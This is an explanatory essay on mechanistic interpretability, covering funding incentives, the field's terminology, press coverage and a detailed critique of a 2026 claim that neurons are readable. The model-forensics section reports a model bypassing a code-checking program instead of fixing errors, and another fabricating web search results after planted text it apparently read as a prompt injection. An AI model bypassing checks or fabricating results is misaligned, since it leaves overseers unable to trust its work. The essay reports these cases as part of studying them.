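Frontier labs have the strongest reason to present their own models as safe and well understood, and outsiders usually can't repeat the work. A researcher has left OpenAI accusing it of suppressing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. But labs earn their money from models, not from interpretability methods, so they can more easily admit that a method has failed. Google DeepMind's team could publish its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders without losing a customer, whereas Goodfire was selling access to sparse-autoencoder features at the time. Goodfire has since published Cammarata's attack on the ideas behind them, so having a product to sell has not stopped it from changing its mind.

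Grant-funded nonprofits don't have to please investors, but they have to persuade donors again every year or two. Many of those donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so an alarming result may help the next application more than a reassuring one. Nonprofits that examine frontier models also depend on the labs for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes for a longer assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI decides how much Transluce will be able to see. This dependence doesn't always stop nonprofits from publishing worrying findings. NPR notes that METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research caused considerable alarm.

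An independent researcher's post may also serve as a job application. A new method with a memorable example is likely to impress an employer more than a careful replication, and the team whose work needs criticism may be the one hiring. The field is small enough for this to matter. Atticus Geiger, whose group received the Open Philanthropy grant for teaching materials, is now one of the 18 people, all from Goodfire, who wrote the company's paper on detecting reward hacking. Goodfire published the paper in September on the website where it also sells its software, and opened its summary with the hacking incident that had embarrassed OpenAI in July. The topic was good for Goodfire's business, but it was also an important safety problem at the time.

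There is no good measurement of how much any of these pressures changes results, but readers can still adjust for them if they know enough about how a study came about. The most useful fact is often how many comparisons a group ran. If a method is no better than its rival and each comparison is a coin toss, a company that runs five has a 97% chance of winning at least one, and it can advertise that result alone.

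| Group | Results that may benefit it | What it should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Its method beats cheaper ones | Investors and their rights, authors' shares, who paid, all comparisons run, any customer veto over publication |
| Grant-funded nonprofit | The risk it studies is serious | Each large donor's share of income, conditions on grants, access requested and refused |
| Independent researcher | A new and striking effect | Current grants, mentors' employers, any pending job application to a team the work concerns |
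| Frontier lab | Its own models are safe and well understood | Authors' shares, who approved publication, what the lab withheld, whether outsiders could check |

Transluce already publishes what share of its income comes from each donor, and it will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Goodfire could use the same standard for its work at OpenAI.

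Disclosure matters less when readers can repeat the work. Anyone can download the models and data Goodfire used in its work with Ai2's models, so a sceptic can rerun that analysis without knowing who paid for it. But a sceptic will have little basis for judging Goodfire's findings from inside OpenAI except the terms under which Goodfire worked.

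## The field's vocabulary and what the public hears

Goodfire, Anthropic and many independent researchers describe their work as mechanistic interpretability, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In the strictest sense, it means explaining what causes a model's output, but people also use the term so loosely that it implies very little about the work.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

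*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal steps inside a network that turn an input into an output. The paper's example is the induction head. Given "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it. This kind of copying would explain how GPT-2 got "plasma" right the second time in nostalgebraist's example. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet it, because they don't explain how the model detects that the text is repeating.

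In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's activations or weights is mechanistic, even one that uses a probe to detect French without testing whether the model uses that information. In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if its authors entered the field through the community that adopted the name, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues, which used causal experiments to trace gender bias in language models, fits both technical senses but not this one, because its authors belonged to an older community of language researchers. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

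| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's work on induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues on gender bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Early academic probes for grammar | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind reading Gemini's written reasoning about a shutdown script | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP scores for a loan model | No | No | No | Yes |

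Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI, which published it in 2020 in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles about image models. At the time, most interpretability of image models relied on heat maps of important pixels, and researchers were losing confidence in them, partly because of Adebayo's tests with randomised weights. Olah wanted a name that would set the study of circuits apart. He and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic, where they switched to language models and, in 2021, compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a finished program.

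Circuits were a new idea in research on images, but language researchers had been studying the insides of their models for years and had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Few of the newcomers knew this work. Many came from outside machine learning, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many academics did not know that the forums existed.

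Research databases still miss much of this work. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, one of the largest databases, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960.

### The complaint about rediscovery

When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing known methods. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes, as Cunningham and colleagues did with "Bob" and "Vanessa". In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two 2020 studies, one by Vig and colleagues and the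 other by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Nanda also classed activation patching as mechanistic but said the 2022 paper, which used it to edit a model, was not.

Failing to cite earlier work is unfair to its authors, but overlooking a known pitfall can waste years of work. By 2018, language researchers had found that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A similar warning about sparse autoencoders came in January 2025, after Google DeepMind's team had spent much of the previous year improving them.

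The newcomers' main defence is that their detailed accounts of mechanisms taught people more about how models behave. The work on induction heads supports this, because it explained how two attention heads work together, while earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, also credit the newcomers with making the field popular. Charities gave millions of dollars in grants, and students wanted to join. Many academics then began to call their own work mechanistic, which gave the word its broadest meaning.

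The two groups have since mixed a good deal, and Geiger now publishes with Goodfire. Some researchers have also tried to make the word strict again. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reserve it for explanations that are causal and that an experiment could prove wrong, among other conditions. Jaburi is an independent researcher, so the demand for rigour also comes from outside universities.

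### Where other terms came from

To a bank's data scientist, a feature is an input such as income. The newer meaning comes from OpenAI, a frontier lab. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts that Olah's team there proposed, in the first article of the Circuits thread, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. SHAP scores features in the older sense, while Neuronpedia catalogues features in the newer sense.

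People also disagree about whether a feature, in the newer sense, must be something the model uses. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a feature as an interpretable property that neurons encode. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, gave a stronger definition in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describing features as directions that represent concepts "the model uses to generate its response". A model can encode a property without using it, so showing that something is a feature in Ho's sense takes more evidence. In the AxBench comparison, choosing the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected a concept did not improve steering towards that concept.

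"Steering" came from academic research, and independent researchers made it popular. Subramani, Suresh and Peters used "steering vectors" in the title of their 2022 paper. Turner and colleagues cite that paper but named their own method "activation addition". "Steering" became the usual word for all such methods. It suggests the control a driver has over a car, which overstates the technique's reliability. For some traits, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

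The word also draws attention to adding the vector rather than to where the vector comes from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested three models on four families of tasks, adding the vector the same way each time but varying the source of the activations used to build it. This alone made a large difference to how often steering worked. The best vectors came from the point where the model was about to produce the behaviour or continue it. Whether the behaviour had already appeared in the text mattered less.

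No lab or company introduced the term "glitch token". Rumbelow and Watkins, who discovered these tokens, first called them "anomalous tokens". Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, notes that people online were calling them glitch, aberrant, forbidden, unspeakable or cursed tokens, while the two of them mostly said "weird tokens". According to *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023), Riley Goodside, known for experiments with prompts, was using "glitch tokens" by June 2023. Researchers later used the term in paper titles.

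"Glitch" describes a symptom, so its meaning is easy to broaden. Land and Bartolo looked for "undertrained" tokens, a term that refers to a cause, and found far fewer tokens than Tang and colleagues did with their broader test.

"Model forensics" is a newer term, and the work had a harsher name at first. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues called it "model incrimination" in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. Singh and Kroiz were MATS trainees, and Nanda was one of their two advisers, so the term came from a nonprofit's training programme with help from a frontier lab. *Model Incrimination*, a version of the research listed at the 2026 ICML conference, kept the old name. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses "model forensics" and describes the work as a neutral investigation into why a model did something alarming.

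The neutral name fits the evidence better, because the post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour seems to have had a more innocent cause. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had apparently treated the planted text as a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore, although its behaviour looked like deception at first.

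The investigators mostly read a model's written reasoning and change the model's environment. In one test, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking had to submit a small code change, but a checking program blocked it because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The investigators suspected laziness. If they were right, the model would bypass the check less often when there was less to fix, and it did. They also let the model choose how thoroughly its work would be reviewed. It did not choose the less thorough review more often after cheating, so they found no sign of a cover-up, though they warn that the model may have recognised the test. None of these experiments requires access to activations, so model forensics is mechanistic mainly in the narrow cultural sense.

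### What a "deception feature" might be

Suppose a feature in a chatbot is active on spy novels, phishing emails and news reports about fraud. A labelling model gives it the label "deception", which is a fair summary of those texts. If readers then see a headline that the chatbot's deception feature was active during a conversation, many will conclude that the chatbot was lying, though the user may have asked how to recognise a scam.

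The problem remains even if the feature is also active when the chatbot lies. Suppose one answer in 100 is dishonest, and the feature is active in 90% of dishonest answers and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the feature would be active in 90 of the 100 dishonest ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of those 585 answers, about 15%, would be dishonest.

To test the further claim that the feature helps cause the lies, researchers would have to change the feature's activation and see whether the model lies more or less often. Calling a false answer "deception" also implies that the model had the information to answer correctly, but a confused model can give the same false answer.

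*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes telling a coherent story about an activation from finding a mechanism that predicts what the model will do. It reports that a component could closely match the arithmetic on the examples that had led to its discovery and then fail in a new setting.

### Demonstrations and podcasts

Many people first encounter features through an interactive demonstration, such as Anthropic's version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Goodfire's Paint with Ember let visitors paint concepts onto a canvas, for instance a dragon with wings and a pyramid, and an image model generated the picture. Such demonstrations are evidence that changing a feature can change the output, but they give visitors little idea of how often the change fails or what else it affects.

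Neuronpedia and other feature browsers are better in this respect because they show the texts that activate each feature alongside its label. Still, a visitor who reads only the labels could easily mistake a "deception" feature for a lie detector.

Podcast guests have time to add caveats, but these don't always reach the introduction. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital introduced the episode with Ho by saying that his team could steer AI with "increasingly surgical precision". Later in the episode, Ho said Goodfire had not yet managed precise edits without unintended side effects. The written summary above the transcript omits this. He nevertheless predicted that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028.

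Other interviews have made the field sound less impressive, but a listener could learn more about its state from Nanda's remarks than from most demonstrations. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described a case where trying to reach near-complete understanding had been useless, but subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts had worked.

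### The press

Glitch tokens suited journalists because anyone could try them. In the test reported in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but answered "182" when asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan". The reporters also contacted the Reddit user with that name, who was amused. Rumbelow gave them the main hypothesis, that the tokens had probably been rare or absent in the training text, but added that this did not fully explain the strange behaviour. The article mistakenly described MATS as an independent research group.

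Much of this was missing from later headlines. Felton (2023), in *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find*, and Landymore, in *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Breaks ChatGPT*, both used "unspeakable", one of the most dramatic names available. Landymore's article, based on the one in Vice, put Watkins's warning that "we're rushing ahead" directly under the headline. Felton's appeared on 9 February 2023, and OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February, so Felton's readers had at most five days to try the words themselves.

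The publicity also helped the research a little. Two people found *SolidGoldMagikarp III* through a video from Numberphile, a YouTube channel about mathematics, and left comments about the games that some of the tokens came from. One explained that discussion of the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons was concentrated on a single Reddit forum and a Discord server, like the counting forum that had produced other glitch tokens.

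Mechanistic interpretability got its most prominent endorsement when MIT Technology Review included it in *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), released on 12 January according to the magazine's press release. The entry names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Neuronpedia and OpenAI as the main players. It describes the three companies' work but doesn't explain what Neuronpedia does, so a reader would learn almost nothing about outside researchers.

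According to the entry, the field aims to map a whole model's main features and the pathways between them. Google DeepMind's team moved away from that goal in December 2025, around when the issue went to press. The entry does mention that researchers disagree about how far the techniques can go.

MIT Technology Review describes its list as educated guesses about which technologies will matter most, "for better or worse". Inclusion is therefore little evidence that particular findings are correct. Another entry, on gene resurrection, reports that scientists dismissed as nonsense a company's claim to have brought back the dire wolf.

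Writers also use comparisons that imply different degrees of understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares a language model to a tomato plant, which people can grow without knowing how it works. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls mechanistic interpretability the science of "reading an AI's mind". MIT Technology Review compares Anthropic's tools to a microscope. That makes features sound like objects already there to be seen, but sparse autoencoders of different sizes can find different features in the same model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could understand. In November 2026, a headline in The Information called Cammarata's work controversial.

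### Do explanations make people trust AI more?

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer explanations with a causal mechanism. A story about a "deception circuit" may therefore convince readers more than an equally good test of how often a model lies. Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found with fraud reviewers. Kaur and colleagues found that scrambled charts barely changed people's willingness to deploy a model.

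Neither study tested news about interpretability. Participants judged individual cases or charts, and many had professional experience with fraud or machine learning. The public usually has less information than these participants did, because news stories seldom include the examples behind a label or the cases where the method failed.

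## A worked case: the 2026 essay claiming that neurons are readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he labelled informal and "a working hypothesis". He argued that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first untangling them. Sam Altman praised the essay within four days, and by the end of November other people had tested some of its claims.

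### The argument

Cammarata disputes superposition, an idea he once helped to establish. Under superposition, features share neurons almost arbitrarily, so researchers have to untangle the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no other published example.

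He has also changed his mind about the famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. If so, it responds to one feature rather than two unrelated ones. Other researchers could test this by showing the model a plain V, which should activate the neuron, and by editing the V out of a picture of a cat, which should reduce the activation.

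Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed readable. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary improvements that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

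He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Instead, he found that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is probably the essay's best evidence, because the two explanations predict different results. The result still depends on who decides whether a neuron is readable.

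Earlier results for language models had been poor. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

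A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to ships when its activation is positive and to tax law when it is negative counts as two poles with one job each. Separating them makes sense because the two signs push the output in opposite directions. But the 90% figure is a share of poles, not of neurons. If the two poles of each neuron were independent, each pole would have one main job in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and in many of those the two jobs would differ.

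Cammarata thinks most of the remaining neurons that seem to mix unrelated things are cases of "recursive generalization". He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but with enough steps a person can connect almost anything. A neuron could generalize from cats to jaguars, then to Jaguar cars, and then to cars in general. A fair test would need a baseline. For example, judges could rate real neurons mixed with random combinations of inputs, without knowing which are which.

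#### His own caveats

Cammarata qualifies the 90% figure in a long note. The share depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, how deep in the network the neuron is, and what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. His tool also made mistakes. It used only the preceding text, so it missed that some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat".

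In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but he warns that these were "relatively small samples". If a random sample of 100 gave 97%, the true share could plausibly be from about 92% to 99%, before allowing for errors of judgement. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but he kept one because early reviewers felt "unanchored" when he took it out.

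### Praise, headlines and objections

The rough number was in a headline the next morning. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), on a Chinese news site, reported that 90% of neurons' functions can be explained. It presented a preliminary estimate about poles as a discovery about neurons. It also misread the estimate, because Cammarata says he understands about 97% of the poles, including those with two jobs. That evening, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* reported that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, a figure that comes from one layer of one retrained image model.

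Frank Landymore (2026) covered the essay for Futurism in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. He reported Altman's praise and quoted a prominent OpenAI researcher who called the essay a "major moment in scientific history". Landymore wrote that AI leaders hoped to find out why agents go on hacking sprees and stop them, but that all this depends on Cammarata being right. Altman may also have had a business reason to be interested, since OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in 2026.

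Three researchers were much less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would make the public too hopeful about the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He said he had not offered a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

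Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look. A label describes the main function of one neuron, but a model's behaviour depends on how neurons work together. The version of Llama that Transluce labelled has 458,752 neurons, which form about 105 billion possible pairs. A researcher could have a correct label for every neuron and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Neither number measures the whole model, and people would have to agree on what "understanding" means before comparing them.

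Earlier publicity for Goodfire fits badly with the essay. Sequoia Capital advertised its podcast episode with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, by mentioning "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Cammarata now argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake and that networks don't need untangling. Someone who believed both claims would conclude that Goodfire had made a breakthrough on a problem that mostly never existed. Still, a company should be free to change its mind, and sparse autoencoders may have found useful features even if he is right.

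### Goodfire's companion paper

On 10 November, Cammarata and four colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which gives the detailed methods that the essay lacked. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% estimate. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, most neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router picks a few of these experts for each token. Each layer also has a shared expert, which is always on.

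For each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2.0 before, it would be about 2.06 afterwards, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. That is a modest increase for removing so many activations, but a small rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute, as Bushnaq warned about sparse autoencoders.

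The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes", each a different function of the neuron. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than the essay's title. In it, the researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and write that "the majority" have one dominant mode, but a majority could be much less than 90%.

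AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test is easy, since even a description that is too broad would usually pass. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues deleted a neuron's strong activations and replaced them with activations predicted from its description. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement would have repaired. For example, if deleting the activations raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement would recover 0.08, the predicted ones would recover about 0.06.

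All of these results depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum user testingthewaters asked what was in the dataset and suggested harder material, such as gibberish, glitch tokens, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Such inputs matter for safety because people most need explanations when a model does something unexpected. The post also proposed a simple baseline test of whether an explanation of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does.

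### Why the share falls while the number rises

The companion paper's sparsity results came from one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a little-known group (inneratom-ai, 2026), reported a test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The group fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons on every token.

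In Gemma 3, a family of dense models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both can be true because the number kept, k, is the share s multiplied by the total N:

k = s · N

The smallest model has about 36,900 neurons, and 37.9% of those is 14,000. The largest has about 1.33 million, and 21.5% of those is 286,000. The share fell by 43%, but the total grew 36-fold, so the number kept grew about 20-fold. For the number to stay at 14,000, the share in the largest model would have had to fall to about 1%.

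| Dense family | Sizes (weights) | Growth in weights | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

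The share fell as models got larger in all four families, and the number of neurons kept grew more slowly than the number of weights. This helps Cammarata's case because it suggests that neurons in larger models are more specialised. But at one second per neuron, a person would need about four hours to read all the neurons behind a single token prediction in the smallest Gemma model, and 79 hours in the largest.

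If a model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, then the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens, or about one in five. A neuron that responds only to the Titanic would be active far less often, so other neurons must be active more often than average. Those neurons may still have one clear function, such as marking the past tense, but they are probably harder to describe than the essay's most striking examples.

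inneratom-ai also recalculated the result for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert alone, and with its neurons included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. The numbers fit a shared expert with 512 neurons in each layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. But that rule keeps every shared neuron, even the weak ones. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them for the same loss. That is higher than 7.8% but still well below the share in the largest Gemma model.

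A second problem is that neurons in an expert can seem selective because of how the router sorts tokens. If a router sent only punctuation marks to one expert, every neuron in it would activate most strongly on punctuation, even if the neuron itself had little to do with punctuation. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may differ there.

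The title *LLMs are not already clean* is stronger than the test supports. The test measured how many neurons a model needs, which doesn't show whether people can understand them, since a neuron that is often active can still do one thing and a rarely active one can be incomprehensible. The post was also the group's first on LessWrong and had no more formal review than the essay it criticised. Its arithmetic is consistent, though, and the models are public, so Goodfire or anyone else can repeat the measurements.

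### Other evidence about neurons

Researchers outside Goodfire had already made a good case for studying neurons directly. Transluce released *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) in November 2025, almost a year before the essay, and it later passed peer review at ICML. The paper found that circuits made of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could be as small and accurate as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

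One of their tests was grammatical agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers looked for a small set of neurons that produced this preference and then ran two checks. First, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation, which should leave the preference intact. Then they did the same to the neurons inside the circuit, which should remove it. They scored each result as

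(m − m₀) / (m_full − m₀)

where m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" in the altered model, m_full is the difference in the intact model, and m₀ is the difference when all the neurons are at their averages. If m_full is 4 and m₀ is 0, a circuit that gives 3.8 by itself scores 0.95, and the rest of the model might give 0.2 without it and score 0.05. An ideal circuit would score 1 on the first check and 0 on the second. About 200 neurons came close to this.

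Earlier studies had made neurons look worse than they were, another case of a field reaching a conclusion partly because of a poor baseline. They had used the list of numbers that a layer's neurons jointly add to the model's activations, which mixes each neuron's contribution with the others. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's own activation, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

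Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron could usually make the model name the state instead of its capital. But the researchers chose the 23 by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

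The 200-neuron circuit is consistent with the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for each token, because the two tests differ. The circuit only has to explain one choice between two forms of a verb, with the other neurons held at their average values, while the larger set has to support every kind of prediction in ordinary text, with the other neurons set to zero. Potts gave feedback on an early version of the Transluce paper, so he probably knew the case for neurons well when he called Cammarata's essay a hunch.

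More support came on 23 November from Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

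#### What people see in the pictures

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of neurons with learned features, and its results favour the features. Its three experiments used 481 participants and two older image models, ResNet50 and VGG16. Some participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that did not, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first set. Others did the same task with a "dictionary" direction, learned from the same layer by a method related to sparse autoencoders.

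In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer without noticing the relevant pattern. For example, if all the contrasting pictures showed monkeys, they could choose the new picture without a monkey. The other two experiments reduced this problem by using contrasting pictures from similar categories. The last two columns below are adjusted for guessing. If someone recognises the pattern in a share r of trials and guesses between the two options in the rest, their score will be r + (1 − r)/2 on average, so r = 2 × score − 1.

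| Model | Neurons, correct | Dictionary, correct | Neurons, recognised | Dictionary, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 52% | 70% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 54% | 63% |

In a study published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Colin and colleagues found that dictionary directions had a larger advantage over neurons in deeper layers, where Cammarata says better designs make neurons readable. ResNet50 already has shortcuts between layers that help deep networks learn, so on his account its neurons should have done fairly well.

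The study measured how easily people spot a pattern in pictures, though, and a neuron can have a single function that people fail to notice. Someone who saw cats and cars might never think of a V shape common to both. The researchers also tested only 80 neurons per model and no language models, and they admit their control for picture categories only partly worked. The results are still a good reason to keep using learned dictionaries for image models, although they don't refute Cammarata.

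### Which claims have support

| Claim | Evidence from Goodfire | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|
| The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape | Cammarata's re-examination | – |
| 99–100% of last-layer neurons in the retrained InceptionV1 are readable | Retrained model that anyone can browse | – |
| About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | Preliminary audits | inneratom-ai plans a test |
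| Models need only a small share of their neurons at a time | 7.8% of expert neurons in one model | Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number |
| Researchers can trace behaviour through neurons | Circuits in one model | Arora and colleagues, Shone and Dunlap |
| Learned dictionaries are unnecessary | Descriptions predict strong activations | Neurons match them for circuits, but people find dictionaries clearer in two image models |

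The essay's best-supported claim, that neurons are useful for tracing circuits, is also its least original, because Transluce had already shown it. The claims that made the essay famous, especially the 90% and 99% figures, still rest on judgements by Cammarata and his colleagues.

Informal review was fast. The companion paper came out 26 days after the essay, and inneratom-ai's test came out 18 days after that, when a journal might still have been looking for referees. Tigges and colleagues had described their rule precisely enough for strangers to apply it to 23 other models. Those strangers found how much leaving out the shared expert affected the 7.8%. A referee could easily have missed this, since few referees would have rerun the experiment.

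It was much worse at directing attention. Altman and the headline writers responded before anyone outside Goodfire had tested the claims, and the best-known critics offered opinions rather than experiments. The posts by inneratom-ai and testingthewaters then received scores of 1 and 7 on LessWrong, and neither received any comments. Early reviewers had made the problem worse by encouraging Cammarata to keep a number he didn't trust much. A referee would more likely have asked how many neurons he had sampled, who had judged them, and how often random combinations would have passed.

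inneratom-ai plans to label neurons and check the 90% directly, which may answer some of this. Cammarata's figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what "one job" means, so the result will be much more convincing if both sides agree on those definitions before the count.

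## Common errors and the tests that catch them

Cammarata's 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often his method would classify a random mixture of inputs as a neuron with one job. Many interpretability claims lack this kind of comparison. Universities and frontier labs omit it as well as startups and forums, and some of the best-documented errors come from those universities and labs.

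### Selected examples

Suppose 5% of meaningless units (neurons, features or other directions in activation space) look coherent by chance. Someone who inspects 1,000 of them will make about 50 false discoveries. The best five will look convincing in a blog post that doesn't mention the other 995.

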